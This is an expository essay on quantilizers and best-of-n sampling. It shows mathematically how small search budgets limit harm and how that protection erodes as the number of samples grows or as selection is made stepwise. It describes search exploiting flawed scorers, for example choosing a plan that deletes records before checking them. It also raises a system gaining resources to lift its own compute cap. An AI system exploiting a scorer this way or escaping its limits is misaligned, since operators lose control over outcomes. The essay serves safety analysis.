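# Limited search compute as accidental mild optimization, and how its safety erodes as budgets grow

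## The claim that weak search is safe search

Many AI systems search for an answer or action by generating candidates, scoring each one and choosing the one that scores best. The number of candidates they can consider depends on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs. A system that can do little search usually acts much like the model that generates its candidates, and some AI safety researchers count this as a form of protection. Developers usually limit search to save money, so any protection is accidental and may not last as compute gets cheaper.

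Suppose an assistant is moving a company's customer records to a new database. A language model drafts ten plans, a second program scores them, and the assistant sends the plan with the highest score to the engineers. Because the scorer rewards speed, it wrongly gives its highest score to any plan that deletes the old records before checking the new copy. If the model drafts such a plan once in a million attempts, the chance of finding one among ten drafts is about 1 in 100,000, and the flaw hardly matters. With the same model and scorer but ten million drafts, the chance that such a plan appears and is chosen is above 99.99 percent.

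The *base policy* is the model, or more generally the probability distribution, that supplies candidates before any selection. Search ranks these candidates by a *proxy score*, an imperfect measure of what the designers want. The *search budget* is how much the system may try before acting, measured in samples, simulations or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Best-of-n sampling*, the method in the example, draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It is popular for steering language models toward human preferences, but it cuts the rate at which a system can produce answers by a factor of n (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*), so ten million drafts take ten million times as much compute as one.

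The search budget can matter even when the flaw is far more common than one in a million. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example of a generator with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, each with probability 0.49, and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a "hack" with probability 0.02 and true quality 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its proxy score to 0.64, just above the best ordinary output's 0.62. The proxy correlates positively with quality across the generator's normal output, so a designer who checked it there would probably approve it. Best-of-n sampling on these numbers gives the following results.

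| Samples drawn (n) | Chance that search returns the hack | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.400 |

True quality peaks at four samples. By nineteen, selection does slightly worse than no selection, although the proxy score is still climbing. Raising the proxy score past the point where true quality starts to fall is called *over-optimization*. A designer with a budget of four samples would see no sign of this problem.

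### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

Stopping at four samples on purpose would be a crude case of *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal well without pushing it to the extreme. Taylor et al. (2016) discuss the term in a research agenda on eight open problems in AI alignment. They want systems that find plans clever enough to do the job and then stop looking for cleverer ones, and they call the formal version of this an open problem. Crude versions have been around for a long time. Programmers stop training a model early so that it does not overfit its data. Game studios cap how many moves ahead a computer opponent can look, because the goal of challenging the player, but not too much, is hard to specify and a shallow search is an easy substitute.

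The obvious design gives the system a threshold and lets it stop at the first plan that passes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a design like this, borrowing the economist Herbert Simon's word *satisficing*, and acknowledged its flaw, which is that a threshold excludes plans that achieve too little but not extreme ones. Taylor et al. illustrate the flaw with an order for at least 1,234,567 paperclips at 99.9 percent confidence. The first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily passes the threshold.

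Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different stopping rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a base policy by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches an ordinary maximizer. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests as a base policy the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. If the task is to cut cancer rates and the score rewards killing patients by some other disease, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan however high it scores, because human planners would almost never propose it.

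The reason this works is a short piece of arithmetic. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy produces output a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Since the quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the probability and scales it back up to one, it can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/q. The factor Q(a)/D(a) is the *density ratio*, how many times likelier search makes an output than the base policy does. Now let c(a) be any cost at all, so long as it is never negative, and suppose nobody has told the system about it. Then

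$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million uses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. The bound doesn't depend on the proxy score, so it holds even if the score is terrible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine, even if the picker hasn't inspected any of the apples.

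Taylor also proved that no system can do better than a quantilizer when the operators know that the base policy has a low average cost but not which outputs incur it. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the output whose probability the system has raised the most, so a system that makes some output 500 times likelier risks 500 times the base cost. If the operators will tolerate at most 1/q times the base cost, the system must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. It gets the highest expected score under that cap by making the best-scoring outputs 1/q times likelier and dropping everything else, which is what a quantilizer does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem and adds that a system has no limit on its worst-case loss if it gives any probability to an output the base policy would never produce.

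The claim depends on an assumption about the base policy. In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey explains the assumption with the example of a teacher who may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes he often makes. Taylor et al. call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers, because it has to meet two conflicting demands. A random draw from it must be safe, and a random draw from its top one percent must be likely to solve the task. Such a distribution is easy enough to find for a routine job, but it is unclear whether one exists for a problem that no human has solved.

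According to MIRI, Taylor's paper acknowledges two further weaknesses of quantilizers. They behave poorly in repeated games, where the factors of 1/q can compound over successive choices. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value. A base policy can then look harmless on average because large gains cancel large losses, but a quantilizer that picks out a slice of its outputs may keep the losses, multiplied by up to 1/q, without the gains. Carey's analysis gives an exact condition for the guarantee, which holds if there is a ceiling on how much better an output can be than its proxy score indicates. Without a ceiling or a floor on that difference, only plain imitation of the base policy has a guarantee.

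Carey also tried the method on three simulated control tasks and games, using human play as the base policy. In one, video pinball, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which he counted as cheating. In all three environments, agents trained to maximize the proxy got high proxy scores but poor true ones, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with simple imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. Three small environments do not settle much, but the results fit the theory, whose guarantee covers harm and not usefulness.

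### The accidental version

The claim is that a small search budget accidentally limits optimization in the way a quantilizer does by design. Taylor et al. came close to stating this in 2016, when they wrote that many AI systems of the day optimized mildly only because they lacked the means and ability to optimize harder. They added that this becomes increasingly hard to rely on as systems improve.

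*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post by Adam Jermyn, makes the link to sampling more explicit. Jermyn's recipe for a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human text, sample from it 1/q times and return the top output, which is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q. On LessWrong, a forum where much AI alignment discussion takes place, people explaining quantilizers to newcomers offer the same shortcut. They say the proper method is to estimate the score that marks the top fraction and reject everything below it, but that drawing N actions and keeping the best is simpler and almost as good. If that is right, anyone who runs a language model with best-of-16 sampling has something close to a 1/16-quantilizer, even if they have never heard of quantilizers.

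Best-of-n sampling resembles quantilization because each of the n draws has only the base policy's chance of producing a given output. Together the draws can make that output at most n times likelier, so n takes the place of 1/q in the cost bound. The two distributions differ even when their caps agree, because a quantilizer chooses at random among the good outputs, while best-of-n sampling always returns the top scorer of its batch. More importantly, someone building a quantilizer picks q based on how much extra risk is tolerable, while the n in a deployed system depends on what samples cost and how much a better answer is worth. If samples get cheaper, n can go from 16 to 16,000.

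Jermyn concluded that training a bigger model would probably be a better use of compute than drawing more samples, because each doubling of the number of samples adds only one bit of selection. Taking the best of 1,000 samples supplies about 10 bits, and taking the best of a million supplies about 20. This inefficiency may explain why some budgets have stayed small, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

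### Three reasons it might be true

People may feel safer with ten samples than with ten million for quite different reasons, and the differences matter because the reasons stop holding at different search budgets.

One reason weak search can be safe is that a system that can barely search cannot do much of anything, harmful or otherwise. In Jermyn's single-sample case, a model that returns one draft of what a competent person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Weakness does make a system safer, but it also makes it less useful, so operators have a strong incentive to remove it. This safety can also disappear while the search budget stays fixed, since a stronger base policy may do in one sample what an older one could not do in a thousand. Taylor et al. also worry that a system tuned to be only just good enough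 might acquire more resources and then start maximizing in earnest, so a cap on compute is a safeguard only while the system cannot raise the cap.

A second reason is that a short search does not find the scorer's flaws, as with the database plans. This protection depends more on the scorer than on the searcher, and it can fail abruptly. Search rarely finds a flaw until the budget nears the inverse of the flaw's frequency, then soon finds it almost every time. How bad the result is depends on the kind of error the scorer makes. In simulations with n from 1 to 65,536, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that true value rose steadily with n when the errors were normally distributed, but never got meaningfully above zero when they had extremely heavy tails, meaning that rare errors could be enormous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a similar analysis of selection from the top fraction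 of a proxy, in which further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the errors grow heavier-tailed relative to the goal.

Testing at a small search budget gives little warning of how a scorer will fail at a larger one. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes for it, and *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The first and mildest is regressional, where the top scorer was partly lucky, so its true quality is a little lower than its score. The second is causal, where changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. The third is extremal, where the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. The fourth is adversarial, where an agent manipulates the proxy on purpose. A team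 that tests its scorer with ten samples per question may see only the regressional form, correct for it, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it understands how its scorer fails.

The remaining reason is closeness to the base policy, the only one of the three that a quantilizer's guarantee covers. Even if the system is capable and search exploits a flaw in the scorer, expected harm cannot exceed the base policy's expected harm times the density ratio. Operators can calculate beforehand how this protection weakens, because the cap rises in proportion to the budget. If the base policy does something disastrous once in a million outputs, best-of-10 sampling keeps the risk to at most 1 in 100,000 and best-of-10,000 to at most 1 in 100. At a million samples the cap reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. The calculation requires the base policy's rate of disaster, and that rate is a guess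 for disasters too rare to expect among the outputs people have inspected.

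## Why choosing among a few samples limits harm

A short lemma shows that the expected harm of a plan chosen from n samples is at most n times that of a single plan drawn at random. Suppose a model drafts ten plans from its base policy. If an operator carried out all ten, the expected harm would be ten times that of one random plan. If the operator instead carries out only one, picked by any method, that plan can't do more harm than all ten together, because no plan does negative harm. The expected harm of the chosen plan is therefore at most ten times that of a random one.

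In symbols, let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be n draws from the base policy D, and let J be the position of the draw that the system returns. J may depend on all the draws, on their scores and on chance. For any set A of outputs,

$$P(X_J \in A) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \in A \text{ and } J = j) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \in A) = n\,D(A).$$

No output, and no group of outputs, becomes more than n times likelier, so the density ratio never exceeds n. The same step works for any cost c that is never negative. Since $c(X_J) \le c(X_1) + \dots + c(X_n)$, taking averages on both sides gives

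$$\mathbb{E}[c(X_J)] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that the limit on the density ratio holds for every "selection rule", meaning any way of picking one draw out of n.

Like the quantilizer's bound, this limit is proved without using the proxy score, so it holds even if an attacker built the scorer to pick the most harmful plan in the batch. If the base policy produces some disaster with probability ε and the draws are independent, a batch of n contains at least one with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is slightly less than nε. No selection rule can return a disaster with higher probability than that, because it can only choose from the batch.

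The same limit applies to other ways of choosing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n outputs and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The method's density ratio is also at most n. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on LessWrong, suggests choosing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, because extreme scores are suspicious. That would help if the dangerous outputs all had the very highest scores. But it still makes every output in the chosen band ten times as likely, just as choosing from the top tenth would, so the worst case is the same.

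A clever system could not get around the limit through selection alone by generating thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, a possibility the same comment also raises. The lemma applies to the whole set of variations, so if the base policy produces one of them once in a million draws, ten draws raise the chance of getting one to at most 1 in 100,000. Generating variations would work only if the system could change the base policy.

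The limit also has a near-converse. *Rejection sampling*, a method that goes back to John von Neumann, can sample from any target distribution whose density ratio against the base policy never exceeds M. It accepts each draw from the base policy with probability equal to the draw's density ratio divided by M, and returns an accepted draw. Each draw has a 1/M chance of acceptance, and accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly. With M = 10, there is less than a 1 percent chance that 46 draws will all fail. More generally, Block and Polyanskiy show that about M·log(1/δ) draws are enough to keep the chance of failure below δ. A budget of n samples is therefore the same restriction as a ceiling of n on the density ratio, up to a logarithmic factor.

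### Best-of-n against the quantilizer

The lemma gives a ceiling for every rule. For best-of-n sampling it is possible to say exactly how much likelier each output becomes. Let u be an output's score percentile, the fraction of base-policy outputs that score no higher. If no single output is common, the percentile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability $u^n$, so the highest of them has probability density

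$$\frac{d}{du}u^n = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the density ratio. It reaches n only at the top of the ranking. With ten samples, an output at the 99th percentile becomes 9.1 times as likely and one at the 90th becomes 3.9 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. The probability stays the same near the 77th percentile.

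When single outputs do have noticeable probability, the formula needs a small correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that best-of-n returns an output with probability $F^n - G^n$. Here F is the chance that a base-policy draw scores no higher than the output, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference F − G is the output's own base probability, so the exact density ratio is

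$$\frac{F^n - G^n}{F - G} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} F^{\,n-1-k}\,G^{\,k}.$$

This is a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so it confirms the n-fold limit in a second way. *BOND* (2024) derives an equivalent sum. In the three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the hack had base probability 0.02 and the top score. Choosing the best of 10 samples makes the hack 9.1 times as likely, and choosing the best of 100 makes it only 43 times as likely, because a probability of 0.02 can't grow more than 50-fold.

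A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same largest ratio, but it applies that ratio to everything in the top 1/n and never picks from the rest. The table compares the two at n = 10.

| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Density ratio at the 95th percentile | 6.3 | 10 |
| Chance of returning an output from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| Mean score percentile | 0.909 | 0.95 |
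| KL divergence from the base policy | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |

The quantilizer gets a better average score than best-of-n for the same worst-case risk. The mean percentile is n/(n+1) for best-of-n and 1 − q/2 for the quantilizer. To reach 0.95, best-of-n needs 19 samples, which gives it a largest ratio of 19, while the quantilizer needs q = 0.1, which gives it a largest ratio of 10. Best-of-n therefore accepts almost twice the worst-case risk for the same average score. This is expected from Taylor's optimality theorem, which shows that the quantilizer is the best rule under a fixed ceiling on the ratio.

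The last row of the table favors best-of-n. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the outputs that search returns, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio, and its unit is the nat. The quantilizer's ratio is always 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. For best-of-n the average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the winner. This gives

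$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.40 nats for n = 10. Even when a quantilizer is weak enough to match best-of-10's mean percentile (q = 2/11), it has a KL divergence of 1.70 nats, although its largest ratio is only 5.5.

Each method is therefore close to the best by its own measure. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n offers essentially the best trade-off between KL divergence and *win rate*, the chance that its output beats a fresh draw from the base policy. Win rate under the proxy score equals mean percentile.

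For rare disasters, the largest factor by which a policy multiplies any output's base probability matters more than its KL divergence from the base policy. Consider a policy that takes a little probability from every ordinary output and adds it to one disaster with a base probability of one in a million. It could produce that disaster about 13 percent of the time with a KL divergence of only 1.40 nats. Best-of-10 sampling has the same KL divergence, but it can raise any output's probability at most tenfold, so its chance of the same disaster is at most 1 in 100,000. KL divergence alone is therefore not enough to distinguish these two policies in a safety argument.

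*Rewind-and-repeat*, a common sampling method which Beirami and colleagues analyze, is an exact quantilizer. The system generates one response at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of base-policy outputs would pass, each passing output becomes 1/w times as likely and the others are never returned. So q = w, and the method takes 1/w draws on average.

A system that draws plans until one passes a threshold is a satisficer, the design that Taylor et al. criticized for accepting any plan above the threshold, including an extreme one. A satisficer that invents its own plans might consider an extreme plan first, but one that draws from a trusted base policy will usually draw an ordinary one first. This protection fails if the threshold is so high that only the extreme plan passes. The system then keeps drawing until it finds that plan, however rare it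 is, unless something else limits the number of draws.

### The KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, although papers had treated the formula as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability $2^{-n}$, so as n grows, it approaches a policy that always returns the better one. That policy's KL divergence from the base policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and best-of-n never exceeds this value. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and grows without limit.

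The formula fails here because the samples repeat. Once a batch contains the best available output, more draws add nothing. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no output has base probability above δ, the true value falls short of the formula by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 10 and δ = one in a million, the error is at most 0.0002 nats. Long open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often do not. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts from a public set of instructions, using the model's own likelihood as the score. For questions like "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well off even at about 20 samples.

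Because the formula is an upper bound, it can overstate the KL divergence but not understate it. The true curve can still mislead, because it can flatten and then rise again. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a model has 200 possible outputs, and the three with the highest scores have probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in 100,000. As n grows, the KL divergence levels off, then rises again near a thousand samples and near 100,000, when search starts to find the next rare output. An operator who saw the curve flatten at a few hundred samples might conclude that the system would drift no further.

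The KL divergence also grows far more slowly than the risk it might be used to measure. The formula gives 1.40 nats at ten samples, 5.9 at a thousand and 12.8 at a million. From ten samples to a million, the KL divergence grows about ninefold, while the ceiling on the density ratio grows 100,000-fold. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a slowly growing logarithm is not a constant.

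### How a rare disaster becomes likely

The n-fold limit is a worst case, and how close a system comes to it depends on how highly the scorer ranks the disastrous output. Suppose again that the base policy produces such an output once in a million draws. The table gives the chance that best-of-n returns it at different rankings.

| Samples drawn (n) | Disaster has the top score | Disaster is at the 99th percentile | Score is unrelated to the disaster |
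|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 109,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the disaster has the top score, search returns it whenever it is among the n samples. When each sample has probability $\varepsilon$ of being the disaster, search returns it with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is about $n\varepsilon$ until n approaches $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a million samples have a 37 percent chance of missing the disaster, so search returns it with probability 63 percent.

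If the score is unrelated to the disaster, harmful outputs are spread evenly over all score percentiles. Search makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. These effects cancel, so more search doesn't make this disaster more likely. For example, a score for prose quality might be unrelated to whether a text contains a particular factual mistake.

As the number of samples n grows, a disaster whose score is high but not the highest becomes more likely at first, then less likely. If its score is at percentile u, its probability relative to the base policy is $n\,u^{n-1}$, which peaks when n is about 1/(1 − u). For the 99th percentile the peak is near 100 samples, where the disaster is about 37 times as likely as under the base policy. At about 645 samples it is back to its base rate, and beyond that it becomes rarer still because a better-scoring output is usually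 chosen instead. Testing at the largest budget therefore doesn't cover the smaller ones. A team that tested at 1,000 samples would almost never see this failure, and if it then cut the budget to 100 to save money, it would raise the risk about 850-fold.

At large budgets, the main concern is a disastrous output that gets the top score, and a base policy usually can't rule one out entirely. Best-of-n returns only outputs the base policy could have produced, but Wahi points out that a standard language model gives some positive probability to every finite string of tokens, unless its developers block some strings outright. Whether search finds an exploit therefore depends on how rare the exploit is and how many samples the system draws.

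Search also makes good outputs more likely. Suppose the base policy solves a task once in 100 tries and the scorer reliably recognizes a correct solution. Best-of-100 then succeeds 63 percent of the time, while the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most 1 in 10,000. A useful budget is above one divided by the success rate and far below one divided by the disaster rate, which for this task means from about 100 samples to well short of a million. If the base policy solves the task only once in a million tries, no budget meets both conditions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. That is fair as a statement about multipliers, but a 60-fold increase from 1 percent does far more good than a 100-fold increase from one in a million does harm, unless the disaster is at least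 thousands of times worse than the success is good, as some disasters would be.

Operators can estimate the multiplier for a given output without seeing the model's probabilities, because this density ratio depends only on the output's rank. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw fresh samples from the model, count how many score below the output, and calculate the ratio from that count. An output that beats 980 of 1,000 fresh samples is near the 98th percentile, so best-of-10 makes it about 8 times likelier and best-of-100 about 14 times. The method is useful when a company can access a model only through an interface that returns text.

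Estimating an output's percentile from fresh samples is least reliable for the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most for safety. If an output beats all 1,000 fresh samples, its true percentile could be 99.7 or 99.9999. With a budget of 10,000 samples, an output at the 99.7th percentile would almost never be chosen, while one at the 99.9999th would be nearly 10,000 times as likely to appear as in a single draw. The estimator of Schweisthal and colleagues also needs at least N − 1 extra samples to evaluate a budget of N, so checking a large budget takes about as much compute as using it once on every test prompt.

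### More samples without a higher ratio

The n-fold limit rises with n only because best-of-n always takes the single highest scorer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a method that instead draws N samples and returns a random one from the best N/M, where the operator fixes M in advance. With 10,000 samples and M = 10, the system picks at random among the top 1,000. Each shortlisted sample has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being returned, so across 10,000 draws the density ratio is at most 10,000/1,000 = 10. This bound stays at 10 however large N becomes.

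This rule comes from asking which policy maximizes the proxy score when every density ratio above M is penalized. The best policy samples from the top 1/M of the base policy by proxy score, which is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. Drawing N samples approximates it closely, with a win rate under the proxy within 1/N of the ideal 1 − 1/(2M).

When the scorer ranks the one-in-a-million disaster highest, best-of-10,000 returns it about once in 100 uses. Sriraman and Block's rule, with the same 10,000 samples and M = 10, returns it about once in 100,000 uses. The two systems use the same compute but differ in risk by a factor of 1,000, so we can't judge risk from the number of samples without knowing the selection rule.

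Operators would gain little performance from this switch. Drawing 10,000 samples and picking one at random from the top 1,000 gives a mean percentile of 0.95, while ordinary best-of-n with ten samples already gives 0.909. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain dominant where users don't need performance to hold up as N grows.

Their analysis of best-of-n also applies the n-fold lemma to the scorer's mistakes instead of to disasters. Let ε be the chance that the scorer and the true preference disagree about which of two base-policy outputs is better. Since best-of-n makes no output more than N times likelier, the chance that they disagree about a selected output and a fresh one is at most Nε. A scorer that misjudges 1 percent of ordinary pairs could misjudge up to 10 percent at ten samples, and at 100 samples the bound reaches 100 percent and rules nothing out. Drawing more samples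 also finds better outputs, so the best N balances that gain against the added errors. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among all methods that can only draw samples and score them.

That result does not carry over to safety arguments, which are about rare outputs with very large effects. Win rate counts how often one output beats another and ignores by how much, so a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one count as the same loss. Sriraman and Block note that earlier proofs against best-of-n relied on rare outputs that have very large effects on expected reward but hardly change the win rate.

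### Selection as a limit on output

One objection to quantilizers is that they add little, even if all this arithmetic is correct. The claim is that a perfect optimizer limited to strategies it can describe in at most $k$ bits performs as well, on any goal, as a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-k}$, if one of the two gets a constant number of extra bits.

One direction of the argument is that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. Suppose a fixed pseudo-random procedure lists strategies as if sampling them from the base distribution. The first strategy in the top $2^{-k}$ by performance should turn up within a few multiples of $2^k$ entries, so its position $m$ takes about $k$ bits to write down. The optimizer can therefore output "carry out strategy number $m$" and do as well as a quantilizer would.

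The quantilizer can match the optimizer if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, so that each k-bit strategy has probability at least $2^{-(k+c)}$ for some constant c. Because the best k-bit strategy alone has at least that much probability, a quantilizer that chooses from the top $2^{-(k+c)}$ of the distribution must pick that strategy or one that performs at least as well.

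On this view, a quantilizer is a powerful optimizer that can communicate with the world only through a narrow channel. Researchers at MIRI had already studied restricting an AI's input and output and generally found the approach unsatisfying, so the critic who made this argument considers quantilizers a failure. The narrow-channel description fits best-of-n well, because a scorer that chooses among 1,024 drafts contributes exactly ten bits, the number of the winning draft, and everything else in the output comes from the base policy.

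The equivalence is about how well the two systems achieve a goal, and it depends on the base distribution. The quantilizer can match the optimizer only if the base distribution gives substantial probability to every short strategy, including the dangerous ones. A distribution over arbitrary short programs does this, but it isn't safe. A base policy that imitates careful people might give a dangerous 20-bit instruction a probability of one in a trillion trillion. An optimizer with 20 bits of output could send that instruction, but a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-20}$ would pick it with probability of at most about one in a million trillion. The objection therefore shows that a quantilizer over an untrusted distribution is no safer than a narrow channel, but it doesn't weaken the n-fold limit when the base policy is trusted.

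An optimizer that can select any entry in a long list of base-policy samples needs about 20 bits to find an outcome that occurs once in a million draws. That is very little information, and some systems could draw a million samples.

### What the proof needs

The proof does not require independent draws, only that each draw, taken by itself, follows the base policy. Drawing the same output ten times wastes the budget but does not break the limit. Independence matters for the exact results, such as the ratio $n\,u^{n-1}$ and the figures in the disaster table. A draw that depends on the results of earlier ones does break the limit. If a model reads its first draft and the draft's score before it writes a second, the second draft comes from a different distribution, and the lemma gives no limit on how likely a disaster is there. The limit also covers only the harm done by the output the system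 returns. If the only way to score a plan is to carry it out, the system does the harm of all n plans before it chooses one.

The guarantee also requires harm to be non-negative. The proof relies on the chosen plan's harm being at most the total harm of all n plans, which can fail if another plan has negative harm, meaning a benefit. Large gains that cancel large losses in the base policy's average therefore invalidate the guarantee for best-of-n, as they do for a quantilizer. The usual remedy is to count only harms and ignore benefits, which raises the base policy's average harm and makes the guarantee weaker but valid.

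The limit on expected harm is also useful only if the base policy's expected harm is finite. It can be infinite if the probability of disasters falls too slowly as their size grows. Even then, choosing among n samples makes any particular disaster at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Finally, the operator needs a base policy whose rate of harm is low and known. The lemma uses that rate to bound the chance of harm from search, but the operator has to measure the rate separately. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that best-of-n has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster with any scorer. The base policy's rate must then be below 1 in 1,000n, and to establish this, they need to inspect about 3,000n outputs and find no disasters. That is 30,000 outputs for ten samples and three million for a thousand.

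## How repeated, stepwise and distilled selection multiplies the limit

The n-fold limit covers a single choice among n complete outputs, but many systems choose more than once. A system may choose after every step of a plan, or its developers may train the model to imitate its own best outputs and then repeat the process. Each further choice can multiply the density ratio, often with very little extra compute, so the number of samples is a poor guide to how far these systems can move from the base policy.

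Suppose three systems attempt a ten-step task, starting from the same base policy and using the same scorer. A *step sample* is one draft of one step. Whole-plan search drafts 40 complete plans and returns the best. Stepwise search drafts four versions of each step and keeps the best before moving to the next. The distilled model drafts a single plan, but its developers have already put it through ten rounds of *distillation*, each of which trained the model to produce directly what best-of-2 search over it would have selected.

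Suppose a harmful plan consists of one particular action at each of the ten steps. The base policy takes each of these actions 10 percent of the time, whatever came before, so it produces the whole plan once in 10 billion attempts. The scorer wrongly gives its highest scores to each of these actions and to the whole plan.

| | Best of 40 whole plans | Best of 4 at every step | One draw after ten distilled rounds of best-of-2 |
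|---|---|---|---|
| Step samples per use | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Largest possible density ratio | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| KL divergence from the base policy, at most | 2.7 nats | 6.4 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Chance of the harmful plan | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 9.8 million |

Whole-plan search uses the most compute and stays closest to the base policy. Stepwise search uses a tenth as much compute but is almost 6,000 times as likely to return the harmful plan.

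### Choosing at every step

The stepwise figure comes from applying the n-fold limit once per step. Write $D(a_t \mid a_{<t})$ for the probability that the base policy takes action $a_t$ after the earlier actions $a_{<t}$. At each step the system chooses among n draws from this distribution, so it makes any action at most n times as likely. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so over T steps

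$$S(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} S(a_t \mid a_{<t}) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} n\,D(a_t \mid a_{<t}) = n^T D(a_1,\dots,a_T).$$

With four drafts at each of ten steps, the ceiling is $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576. The harmful plan falls short of it because an action with a 10 percent chance sometimes appears more than once among four drafts, and the extra copies add nothing. The chance that at least one of four drafts contains the action is $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$, which is 3.4 times the base rate instead of 4. Over ten steps, the plan's probability is $0.344^{10}$, about 0.000023, or 230,000 times its rate under the base policy. Plans made of rarer actions come closer to the ceiling.

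The chance of the harmful plan also climbs quickly with the budget, from about 1 in 280 with 8 drafts per step to 13 percent with 16 and 71 percent with 32. Stepwise search with 16 drafts uses 160 step samples, while whole-plan search would need about 1.4 billion plans, or 14 billion step samples, to reach the same risk.

Developers choose stepwise selection because it multiplies good outcomes too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares selecting whole sequences with selecting part by part, in a simplified model where a sequence's score is the average score of its parts. Long sequences tend to score close to the average, so the number of whole sequences needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with length. With stepwise selection, the number of samples needed per part doesn't depend on length. For example, if each step of a 100-step task comes out right half the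 time, four drafts per step get about 94 steps right, while finding a whole plan with at least 90 right steps would take around 65 quadrillion drafts. The paper acknowledges that real text isn't this simple, and stepwise search has to run the scorer at every step, which can take a lot of compute.

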